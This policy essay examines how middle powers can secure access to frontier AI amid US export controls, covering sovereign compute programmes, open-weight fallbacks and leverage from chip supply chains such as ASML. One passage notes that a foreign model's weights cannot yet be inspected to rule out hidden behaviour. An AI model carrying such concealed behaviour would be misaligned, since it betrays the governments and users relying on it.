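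Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, but only if they have access. If a country loses access, its attackers can still run open-weight models or open ordinary commercial accounts under false pretences. The country could then face attacks that use strong AI without having strong AI for its own defence. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such a country to an underfunded organisation with old computer systems, which becomes easier to attack and cannot adopt the new defences.

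This argument is stronger for software that only one country uses, because a cut-off would do most of its harm there. When the makers of Firefox used advanced models to fix hundreds of flaws, the repairs reached users in every country, including those whose governments had no access to the models. A national tax system or a regional water utility doesn't benefit in this way, because somebody with access has to examine that particular system. Woodward and Rogoyski also concede that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think a poor state almost certainly gains more security today from fixing these than from training a model.

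Their recommendations come in layers:

- **Guarantees between governments.** These should include published criteria for any restriction, consultation in advance, exceptions for allies, and remedies.
- **Several suppliers.** Important organisations should use at least two, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model as a further fallback.
- **A fallback at home.** The weights should be stored in the country, with enough chips to run them, because a download site can close as easily as an API. Operators should practise switching over.
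- **Shared capacity.** Small states can pool money for computing that none could afford alone.
- **Skills and basic security.** A country needs people who can test and run models, and systems that are hard to break into in the first place.

Guarantees are meant to make a stoppage less likely, fallbacks shorten the time needed to replace a supplier, and basic security reduces a country's losses in the meantime. The advice to use suppliers from different producing countries is the hardest to follow. In practice it means combining American and Chinese models, and the US government was reported in July to be considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A government's main supplier and its fallback could therefore both depend on American policy.

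One objection Woodward and Rogoyski consider is that controls on software always fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that controls may fail slowly, and that a country shut out for a year during rapid progress would suffer real harm. This seems right, although the harm would be smaller if open-weight models stayed close behind the best closed ones.

The jump in AI's hacking ability between the March and July tests gives little support to another objection, that this ability may level off and an older model would then be good enough for defence.

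The June order may also have been an aberration, since it lasted less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Their argument gained some support in late June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners because the government had asked it to delay a wider release. The November chip rule removed the only published control on model weights, so the government has no standing rule with known criteria to apply if it wants to restrict a model again. Another letter would be the obvious way to do it.

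### Could a guarantee bind the state that gives it?

A company can offer only a weak guarantee of access, because it has to obey its own government. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. That promise gives customers some protection, but a lawsuit takes months and the service could be suspended in the meantime.

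A promise from Washington would be stronger, but in June 2026 one department acted alone. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required. A promise negotiated by American diplomats might therefore not have stopped Lutnick's letter. Even a published regulation can be short-lived. The Diffusion Rule gave eighteen allies preferential treatment in federal law, but the next administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

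Congress could write exceptions for allies into the export control law, which would make them harder to set aside. But the United States has no comprehensive AI statute, and after the June episode lawmakers were considering new limits on foreign access, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, so a statute could leave allies worse off.

Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because no assurance of access was fully credible. Allies know that a government worried about its security will not promise to keep supplying a dangerous technology in every circumstance.

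A narrower promise might be more useful. Washington could keep the right to cut off a model but agree to give allied governments and power companies 30 days' notice, so that they had time to switch to a fallback. In most disputes, this would be a small concession for the United States. The promise would be weakest in an emergency like that of 12 June, when officials believed that a flaw was already exposing dangerous abilities. Allies could ask that their cyber defence agencies keep access even then. They would have to rely on Washington's word unless they had something to withhold in return.

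### Chips in exchange for regulation

Some states might accept conditions on their chip supply if those conditions made AI safer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out such a bargain. Governments would require companies to report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. An international agency would certify each country's rules, and a country without certified rules could not import advanced chips. To enforce this, suppliers would give every chip an identity number, and inspectors would randomly check where the chips were.

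Chips suit this purpose because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, while the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each. The plan assumes progress will keep depending on large amounts of computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 8,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years. The agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds, and whoever set them would hold much of the power.

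Some importing states would have more say than others. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the AI summits and the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members at the time included Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. These countries could plausibly help write the standard, because their testers already work on the methods. Malaysia and Thailand, which were outside the network, would more likely have to choose between adopting a finished standard and going without chips.

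The threat of losing imports also works poorly against the United States, where most of the risk arises, because it hosts most of the labs and controls the chip designs. Thailand, meanwhile, trains no frontier models but would have to prove that it could regulate them. Belfield's scheme would put American rules under international monitoring too. If Washington agreed, importing states would gain an outside check on the labs, which they now lack. If it refused, importing states would be adopting conditions set by the United States in order to get its chips.

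Non-nuclear states could bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it needed their signatures, but the United States can restrict chip exports without other countries' agreement, as it did in November 2026. The conditions it set then concerned keeping Chinese companies out of data centres, not how safely a country regulates AI. Importing governments could comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

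## Building national capability

A government that cannot get a reliable promise of supply can build some of what it would otherwise lose. Sovereign AI is the ability of a state to run, adapt or build AI systems without another state's permission. It comes in degrees, because an AI system has several layers and their prices differ enormously. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for most of them, which largely determine what a state can afford:

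| Layer | What it takes | Small state | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Laws on who may hold national data and audit the systems that use it | Yes | Yes |
| Skilled people | Tens of millions of dollars a year for testing and training | A small team | Yes |
| Adapting a model | Under $10 million to train an open-weight model further on local data | Yes | Yes |
| Running a model | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | For essential government work | For government and critical infrastructure |
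| Data centres | About $40 billion for one gigawatt | A few megawatts | Hundreds of megawatts, mostly with private money |
| Training a frontier model | $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips, plus scarce researchers | No | Only as a very large gamble |
| Chips | Decades of experience in design and manufacturing | No | Some designs, but not the whole supply chain |

The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. The cost of matching an older model falls steadily, so a determined state can always build a model as capable as the previous year's frontier. Such a model is useful for many purposes, but the state may face attackers who use newer ones.

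National programmes also tend to bring in foreign partners. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the projects it tracked had at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. It correctly concluded that a national data centre mostly moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. The move can still be worthwhile, because a country can lose access to a foreign model far faster than it loses the use of chips it already has.

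### Isambard-AI and a frontier cluster

Britain has committed up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. Under the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), more than £1 billion of this will expand the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers and companies, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second). Up to £750 million more is for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

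The UK government wants the country to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", for both prosperity and national security. To that end, its roadmap guarantees computing time to the AI Security Institute and to the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million effort to back British AI companies.

The main machine in the research resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which draws about 5 megawatts. A frontier training cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, or 26 to 36 times as much. If both did the same amount of work per watt, a training run that took the cluster 100 days would take Isambard-AI seven to ten years, and nobody else could use it in the meantime.

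Better training methods would eventually make up the difference. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then in a little over three years Isambard-AI could do the same job in 100 days. But AI's hacking ability improved markedly just between March and July 2026, so three years is a long delay. The planned twentyfold expansion won't close the gap either, because the government expects demand for compute at the frontier to rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

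The early results show a similar difference in scale. Within three months the fund had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). A GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would supply 67 million in four weeks. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, the largest award to a single company is one million hours, which the same cluster would supply in ten hours.

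Awards of this size suit specialised models, such as those for drug discovery. A consortium of British firms is also building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. Not all of the fund's investments reduce dependence on American companies. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) lists an investment in Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

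### Canada, South Korea, India and Switzerland

Canada's government released a new AI strategy on 4 June 2026, eight days before the American order that cut off Anthropic's strongest models. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, states that the country's infrastructure must not depend on platforms that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. Under its "build-partner-buy" approach, Canada should build key capabilities at home where possible, and otherwise work with allies or buy what is on the market.

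Canada's 2024 budget committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing, according to the OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). Private partners have proposed 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030, enough for about five of today's frontier clusters. The government estimates that Canadian businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts by then, of which the proposed capacity would cover about 15%, and it expects large foreign cloud companies to provide much of the total. Officials were still finalising the partnerships when the strategy came out. The public supercomputer it promises is due by 2031.

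South Korea has run the most direct test of whether a middle power can train a competitive model. In June 2025 it launched a national programme aimed at reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's best models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Five consortia entered, and the government's support for chips, data and staff was about 200 billion won ($136 million), according to The Korea Times (2025).

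In August 2026 the best of the four remaining Korean models scored 47 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Three leading American models scored between 61 and 63, so the target would have required more than 57, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Reaching about three-quarters of the American score is impressive for a public outlay smaller than most estimates for training one frontier model. But the score is not necessarily proportional to ability, and the abilities the Korean model lacks may be the ones that matter most for cyber defence. The judges then eliminated the top scorer, Motif Technologies, apparently because users found its model less helpful than the others. One of the remaining teams, led by SK Telecom, has supplied a model for defence applications.

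Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the South Korean government is now planning a much larger programme, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited cyber threats as one reason, and officials have pointed to Anthropic's Mythos as evidence of how fast the field is moving. The money would buy roughly one cluster of 100,000 chips, with little left for researchers or electricity. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to set a clearer goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The original programme also began as an attempt to reach the frontier.

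India and Switzerland have chosen goals that don't require them to keep up with American labs. India supports models trained on Indian languages, such as Sarvam, which health and education services already use. India also has a new supercomputer, paid for by the United Arab Emirates and built with American chips. Chatham House describes India's aims as mainly social: improving healthcare and farming, and offering services in more languages. Improved security is a by-product, because these services rely less on models that another government can withdraw.

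Switzerland's public model, Apertus, has a more explicit link to security. Its makers designed it to be fully open so that outsiders can audit it, and to let users avoid relying on foreign companies. Apertus also shows that a rich country of about nine million people can have its own model if it settles for one below the frontier.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A government can get a stronger model for much less money by storing one trained elsewhere than by training its own. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Moonshot AI released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 chips. A frontier cluster costs $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, including the surrounding equipment. At that price, the hardware to run one copy would cost $2–3 million. A small state could afford several copies, although the cost would rise with the number of people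 using the model at once.

When a government runs a copy of an AI model on its own servers, nobody abroad can switch it off, and prompts and files stay in the country. That privacy is hard to guarantee with a hosted service. Chatham House explains that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, and that China requires companies to give the state access to data they store in China.

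But a stored copy will become outdated, and China could stop its companies from publishing newer models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts see this as a real possibility, for example if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. A country with a stored copy would still have it, but would fall behind countries with newer models.

Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, so a government that puts a foreign model into its tax office or power grid needs people who can test it and limit which systems it can access. A model that performs well overall may also be weak in the area a government cares about most. British and American government testers, for example, found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking tasks.

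The United States may also object. After reports in July that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association of small technology companies wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It argued that running published weights on one's own servers is different from using a service that a foreign adversary controls, and should not face the same restrictions. Microsoft, Nvidia and others separately defended open models in public, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. An American rule could make a government choose between using weights already stored in Ottawa or Seoul and staying on good terms with its main supplier of chips.

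### Pooling money and machines

If 18 countries shared the cost of one frontier cluster equally, each would pay about $170–280 million. Many states that could never afford a cluster alone could afford that share. The European Union is trying a similar approach on a larger scale.

EU countries already share a network of 19 "AI Factories", which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers. In July 2026 the EU called for bids to build up to seven much larger "gigafactories". EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, says in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that the aim is to strengthen resilience and strategic autonomy. Four sites would have at least 75,000 chips each and three at least 100,000. All seven would together have at least 600,000, slightly more than the 550,000 in a single American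 cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

Most of the headline €30 billion for the EU's AI gigafactories is not yet firmly committed. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Further EU money depends on the next long-term budget, and companies are supposed to pay for most of the rest. Those companies will need paying customers, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

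Siting is equally awkward because governments would rather pay for a data centre at home. Under EuroHPC's rules, a country's pledge lapses if no gigafactory is chosen on its territory, as EuroHPC JU explains. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are all backing plans for the largest hubs, according to Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. There are only three large sites, so at least two of these countries will miss out unless some share. The rules allow a gigafactory to span several countries, which helps politically but makes it harder to use all the chips for one training run.

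Control of the sites is also a concern, because private consortia will operate them and EuroHPC and participating governments will buy computing time from them. In an emergency, a ministry in Athens and a company in Munich might want the same chips, so the contracts need to settle in advance who gets priority. The chips will still be mostly foreign. According to CDE Almería, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

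A group of countries can share a trained model more easily than computing hardware, because every member can keep a full copy at almost no cost and no member can cut off another. Chatham House cites two regional examples, the European OpenEuroLLM project and Singapore's SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. Both are meant to serve languages that large companies neglect. A coalition that wanted a frontier model would still need the hardware to train it.

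### Three weeks without American models

The June 2026 cut-off affected only two models. It would have been a harder test if every American model had become unavailable abroad for three weeks that month while chips already installed outside the United States kept running.

South Korea would have had the best replacement for ordinary work, because several of its companies had recent models. France could have turned to Mistral and Canada to Cohere. In India, the health and education services that use Sarvam could have kept running, and Swiss users would have had Apertus. Britain's national model was unfinished, but officials could have used Isambard-AI to run an open-weight model for cyber defenders and some ministries. To do this quickly, they would have needed to store the weights beforehand, practise the switch and be willing to push researchers off the machine.

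The largest projects would have contributed nothing because they are not yet running. The EU wants its gigafactories to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), and Canada's supercomputer will come later. None of the six programmes had a substitute for Mythos in finding unknown software flaws. Even Kimi K3 would have arrived too late, since Moonshot released it in mid-July.

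If a country lost access to foreign AI models for three weeks, it would most need a domestic backup that it had already practised using, which would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If the loss lasted three years, stored models would fall far behind, and countries with experience training their own, such as South Korea, would be much better placed to improve them.

### Deployment or model building

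Some analysts think middle powers should care less about building models. In RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, guest contributors Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern argue that using AI widely often matters more than having a slightly better model. They accept that some military systems need the best models, but say a factory, hospital or shipping company can get most of the benefit from one that is nearly as good, if it changes how people work. They propose that Britain and Canada buy and test AI together, share military trials and exchange experts.

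The evidence from national programmes partly supports them. South Korea missed its target for model performance. Canada has a leading research community, but only 12% of its businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need a frontier model.

But deployment also increases how much a country can lose if it loses access to foreign models. Canada wants 60% of its businesses to use AI by 2034. If it gets there with American models alone, a cut-off would hit five times as many businesses as today. The deployment strategy is therefore much safer if each important user also has a fallback, but providing fallbacks requires some of the spending on chips, stored models and skilled people that the strategy was supposed to avoid.

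*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) argues that supporting domestic AI companies could also give Britain something to trade for access to American and Chinese models. Its examples include Fractile and Olix, two young British AI infrastructure companies. This would work only if the United States or China needed what such companies make and could not soon get it elsewhere, which does not yet seem to be true of either company.

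## Leverage from supply chains, energy, capital and markets

Some states already supply things that American and Chinese AI developers need and cannot soon get elsewhere. *Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how this becomes power. Global networks grow unevenly, so much of their traffic runs through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can learn a great deal about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") and can also cut users off (the "chokepoint effect").

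One of Farrell and Newman's case studies is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials used its records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but the push to use it in these ways came mostly from Washington. Farrell and Newman say that a state needs effective jurisdiction over a hub and domestic institutions and norms suited to using it, so having the hub on its territory is not enough.

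Most American allies have weak institutions for controlling chip industry exports. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares their export laws with American ones. No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with its technology. The Netherlands can require a licence to export a chipmaking machine, but it has no comparable power over the chips that a factory in Taiwan later makes with it.

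### What AI developers need from other states

The replacement times below are rough judgments about how long American developers would need to find an adequate substitute.

| Asset | Main holders outside the United States and China | Position | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Netherlands (ASML) | Only maker | A decade or more |
| Manufacturing of advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | 80% of the market or more | Five to ten years |
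| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Most of the market | Two to four years |
| High-end chipmaking chemicals | Japan | Dominant | Several years |
| Sites and electricity | Gulf states, Canada, Nordic countries and others | Many competing hosts | One to three years |
| Capital | Gulf states | Useful, but a small share | Months |
| Minerals | Australia, Chile and others | Varies, and China refines much of the supply | Years for some |
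| Skilled people | Britain, Canada, India and others | Widely spread | Years, but people can emigrate |
| Customers | European Union, Japan, India and others | Large markets | No full substitute |

Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99% of the world market for lithography scanners and steppers in 2019, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. These machines use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but it competes with Japan's Nikon and Canon in an older kind that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Japan is also strong in chemicals, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern. Pan's *How US-Japan-Netherlands agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China* describes Japanese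 suppliers as dominating the high end of the photoresist market.

Private companies own most of these assets, so a government that wants to use them as leverage has to order its own firms to give up sales. Engineers are even harder to withhold, since a democracy can't easily stop them from taking jobs in California.

Some assets might be more useful as sources of information than as supplies a country can threaten to cut off. TSMC knows years ahead which chips its customers plan to build, and a country that hosts a data centre can see how much electricity it draws. Governments that want warning of large training runs could use such information without cutting off chips or power.

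### When a threat works

Two conditions have to hold before a state can get a concession by threatening to withhold something. The first makes the threat credible:

*G* > *K* + *R*

*G* is what the state can expect to gain by carrying out the threat: the value of the concession multiplied by the chance that a real stoppage would secure it. *K* is the cost of the stoppage to the state itself, mainly in lost sales, and *R* is the cost of the target's retaliation. The second condition determines whether the target should give in:

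*L* × *T* > *D*

Here *L* is the target's average monthly loss, *T* is the number of months it needs to find a substitute, and *D* is what it would lose by conceding.

Suppose a state is the only supplier of a chipmaking machine, and it threatens to stop exports unless the country that hosts the frontier labs requires independent safety tests before each release. In this illustrative example, the host country would lose $1 billion a month for 60 months, or $60 billion, while the tests would cost its labs $10 billion in delays. The host country should concede if it believes the threat.

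But the supplier values the tests at $40 billion and thinks a stoppage has a 50% chance of securing them, so *G* is $20 billion. A stoppage would lose it $8 billion in sales, and it expects another $25 billion of damage from tariffs, chip restrictions and reduced military support. Because the total expected loss of $33 billion is greater than *G*, the host country can ignore the threat, even though the machine is worth far more to it than the concession would cost.

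As with chips, the losses start small because installed machines keep working, but they grow much sooner if the supplier also withdraws maintenance. *T* also depends on what other suppliers do. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American chipmaking equipment it lost access to in 2022 on its own, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

### ASML from 2018 to 2026

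The Netherlands has the strongest asset in the table and has restricted its export for seven years, so it is the best available test. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that American officials then looked for a legal way to block the sale. Their rules at the time covered a foreign product if American components made up more than 25% of its value, and an audit found that the EUV machine was below that threshold.

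US officials turned to persuasion instead. They held at least four rounds of talks, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, he received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and the $150 million machine was never shipped.

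The 2018 licence is good evidence of what the Dutch government would have done without outside pressure, which researchers rarely know in such cases. The government had considered the sale and approved it. The United States then persuaded it to change its mind, although no law could have forced it to.

The United States made its next, larger request after October 2022, when it stopped its own companies from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It needed the Netherlands and Japan to keep their companies from taking over those sales, and to restrict lithography machines that no American company makes. This was the best time for the Dutch to ask for something in exchange. The three governments reached a deal in January 2023 but never published its terms, so outsiders cannot be sure what Washington gave in return.

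The known concessions are commercial. Dutch and Japanese officials worried that foreign competitors would replace their companies in China, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. The United States had already made its own firms give up business there. In December 2022 it also blacklisted SMEE, China's leading lithography company. CSIS thinks this probably helped win over both allies, because it made it harder for SMEE to buy the foreign parts it needed to catch up.

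China's ambassador in The Hague also made a threat, warning in 2022 that Dutch cooperation with Washington would "not be without consequences". The Dutch government still required licences for some DUV machines from September 2023, and it widened the rule in September 2024 and April 2025. Its ministers always gave national security as the reason, as trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher did in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). But Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Dick Schoof told an interviewer that the Biden administration "pushed very hard" and that the Netherlands and the United States were "aligned" on China. Both statements can be true, since the Dutch may have come to share a worry that they had not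 acted on in 2018.

Washington went beyond persuasion in December 2024, when it extended its controls to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. In CSIS's reading, the definition of American origin covers practically every chip in the world. The law firm Blank Rome (2024) notes that the rule could exempt exports from countries that had enacted "equivalent" controls. The Dutch tightening of export controls in April 2025 fits this arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* explains that the change let ASML apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

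The Dutch government therefore kept the right to issue licences, as long as its rules stayed close to the American ones. It may also have gained some goodwill. The Netherlands was one of eighteen allies with preferential access to chips under the AI Diffusion Rule, but Ireland and Spain had the same access without controlling anything comparable to ASML. Dutch users lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, as did everyone else.

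The Netherlands still had some useful discretion over exports of chipmaking equipment to China. ASML still sold many older machines there, and China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, as Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. A bill now before Congress would remove most of that discretion. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allied supplier countries 150 days, with one possible extension of 90 days, to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If an ally refused and diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to control that country's machines itself. The bill covers foreign products with any American content, whereas the rule in 2019 required more than 25%. If an ally adopted the restrictions and later weakened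 them, American controls would return within 60 days.

The Dutch government has resisted more openly than in 2019. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied in Washington in June, the same week he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact. In November he told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill exceptionally unwise and said the cabinet would write to Congress (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*). Neither man has publicly threatened to withhold machines or maintenance from American factories.

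The sums at stake help to explain their caution. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, cites a JPMorgan estimate that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. That would hurt, but the company is growing fast, with record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and a profit of €5 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Conceding has so far done the Netherlands much less harm than a serious dispute with its main military ally might. The bill's sponsors hope to attach it to the annual defence bill before the end of the year.

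From 2019 on, Washington decided the direction of Dutch policy, while The Hague had some say over its pace and scope. The Dutch have used their hub only against China, as the United States wanted. Nobody knows how Washington would respond if the Dutch used it to ask something of American labs.

### South Korean memory

An AI processor can't run at full speed without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the supply. The American company Micron makes nearly all the rest, so the United States already has a substitute and would mainly need to expand its production. That would still take years, and a shortage during that time would slow the construction of every large data centre, so a Korean threat to withhold supply could meet the second condition.

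South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix own large chip factories in China that depend on American equipment. When Washington restricted that equipment in 2022, it gave both companies one-year permits to keep buying it. A senior American official said the next step would probably be a cap on how advanced their Chinese factories could become. The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned factories from its countrywide ban. These exemptions are valuable to South Korea, and Washington could withdraw them.

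The December 2024 rule also covers foreign-made high-bandwidth memory produced with American technology, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China's Advanced Semiconductor Industry*. Washington can therefore restrict Korean sales to China. It has no equivalent power to make Korean companies ship to America, so Seoul could in principle withhold memory from American buyers. But South Korea relies on American troops for its defence and on Nvidia's chips for its national AI programme, and there is no public sign that it has tried to use its memory supply to gain a say in how labs test their models.

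### Gulf money and electricity

Capital is the easiest of these assets to replace. Gulf state funds own small stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but Brookings expects five American companies alone to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. A cancelled $10 billion investment would equal less than 1.5% of that amount. An investor can refuse to join a lab's next funding round, but it can't take back money the lab has already spent on chips.

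Electricity gives the Gulf states more to bargain with, because a data centre needs land and a grid connection as well as money. Before construction, a developer can choose another country. Once it has spent about $40 billion on a one-gigawatt site, it cannot move the buildings, and the host government could demand new terms. Doing so would frighten off later investors, and the government would still need American licences for the next generation of chips.

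When the United Arab Emirates bargained for American chips, it promised the United States that it would limit cooperation with China. This was a security commitment of a sort, but no public term of the arrangement requires an American lab to test a model or delay a release.

Some British writers want to copy the economic part of this bargain. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, by Coleman and Lawrence, notes that American developers are short of sites, power and public tolerance for data centres. It proposes that Britain offer them good terms for hosting in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. If Washington restricted access again, the labs would have money tied up in Britain and contractual reasons to lobby on its behalf. Britain has less to offer than the Emirates, though. Coleman and Lawrence cite an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in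 Britain than in the United States, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer.

### Why states have not traded these assets for safety

No government appears to have offered or withheld machines, memory, capital or electricity to make a frontier lab safer. Governments may have set such conditions secretly, particularly in the unpublished deal of January 2023, but everything known about that deal concerns China's access to technology.

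Access to customers is the clearest exception. The EU's AI Act makes safety duties a condition of selling general-purpose models in Europe, and Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes it as the source of the first binding rules aimed at frontier AI companies. Market access is easier to use as leverage than the supply of a machine because the rule applies to every seller, an ordinary regulator enforces it, and no European exporter has to give up sales. However, a lab may keep a product out of Europe instead of complying.

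Britain's early access to Anthropic's models is a weaker exception. Coleman and Lawrence attribute this access to the AI Security Institute's technical skill, which was useful to Anthropic. But the arrangement was voluntary, and Anthropic reportedly did not offer it for its next model.

Other examples are lacking partly because governments have wanted other things more. The Dutch wanted to protect ASML's business and their own authority over it, and the Emirates wanted chips. Even writers on leverage tend to treat it as a way to get access or income. The Astralis Foundation does want middle powers to use leverage for safety, and how they could do so is one of the research topics it will fund in a programme of about $10 million.

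A common explanation for the weakness of states like the Netherlands is that their products contain American technology, which can subject them to American export rules. This explanation has become stronger as Washington has lowered the threshold for American content from 25% to almost nothing. It does not explain why the Dutch stopped the sale of an EUV machine in 2019, when American law did not cover the machine. American content also matters more for sales that Washington wants to prevent than for sales it wants to continue. The lack of Dutch legal tools may be the larger obstacle to a safety bargain. ASML sells to chipmakers, so a Dutch refusal to export would affect TSMC first and a lab in San Francisco only indirectly. To target the lab, the Dutch government would need to control chips made with ASML's machines, as the American rule does.

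Dependence on the alliance fits the evidence best. It was Washington's main source of leverage in 2019, and it also makes *R* large for South Korea and Taiwan, because no chip sale is worth losing American protection.

The interests of domestic companies come second. The Dutch government overrode ASML's wish to sell to China. In a dispute with American labs, however, both ASML's interests and the alliance with the United States would give the government reason to do nothing. ASML's record profits come from the AI boom, and a Dutch demand that slowed the labs down could reduce its orders.

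The Netherlands can stop the supply of EUV machines alone, since nobody else makes them, but it would need partners to share the retaliation. In the earlier example, suppose that two more states value the safety tests at $40 billion each and join the threat. The members' combined expected gain is $60 billion. If the target can raise its retaliation only to $40 billion, the total cost is $48 billion and the threat becomes credible. Proposals for collective bargaining also have to deal with the possibility that the target offers one member a private exemption, as Washington did with permits for individual companies' factories.

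When the Dutch first agreed to restrict DUV machines in 2023, the EU had no common approach to export controls, according to JD Supra. Europe is more united now. Jetten says that several European countries are willing to act together against the MATCH Act, and the EU's trade commissioner has publicly objected to it. They want to keep control of their own exports, including ASML's sales to China.

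## Siding with a great power or hedging between two

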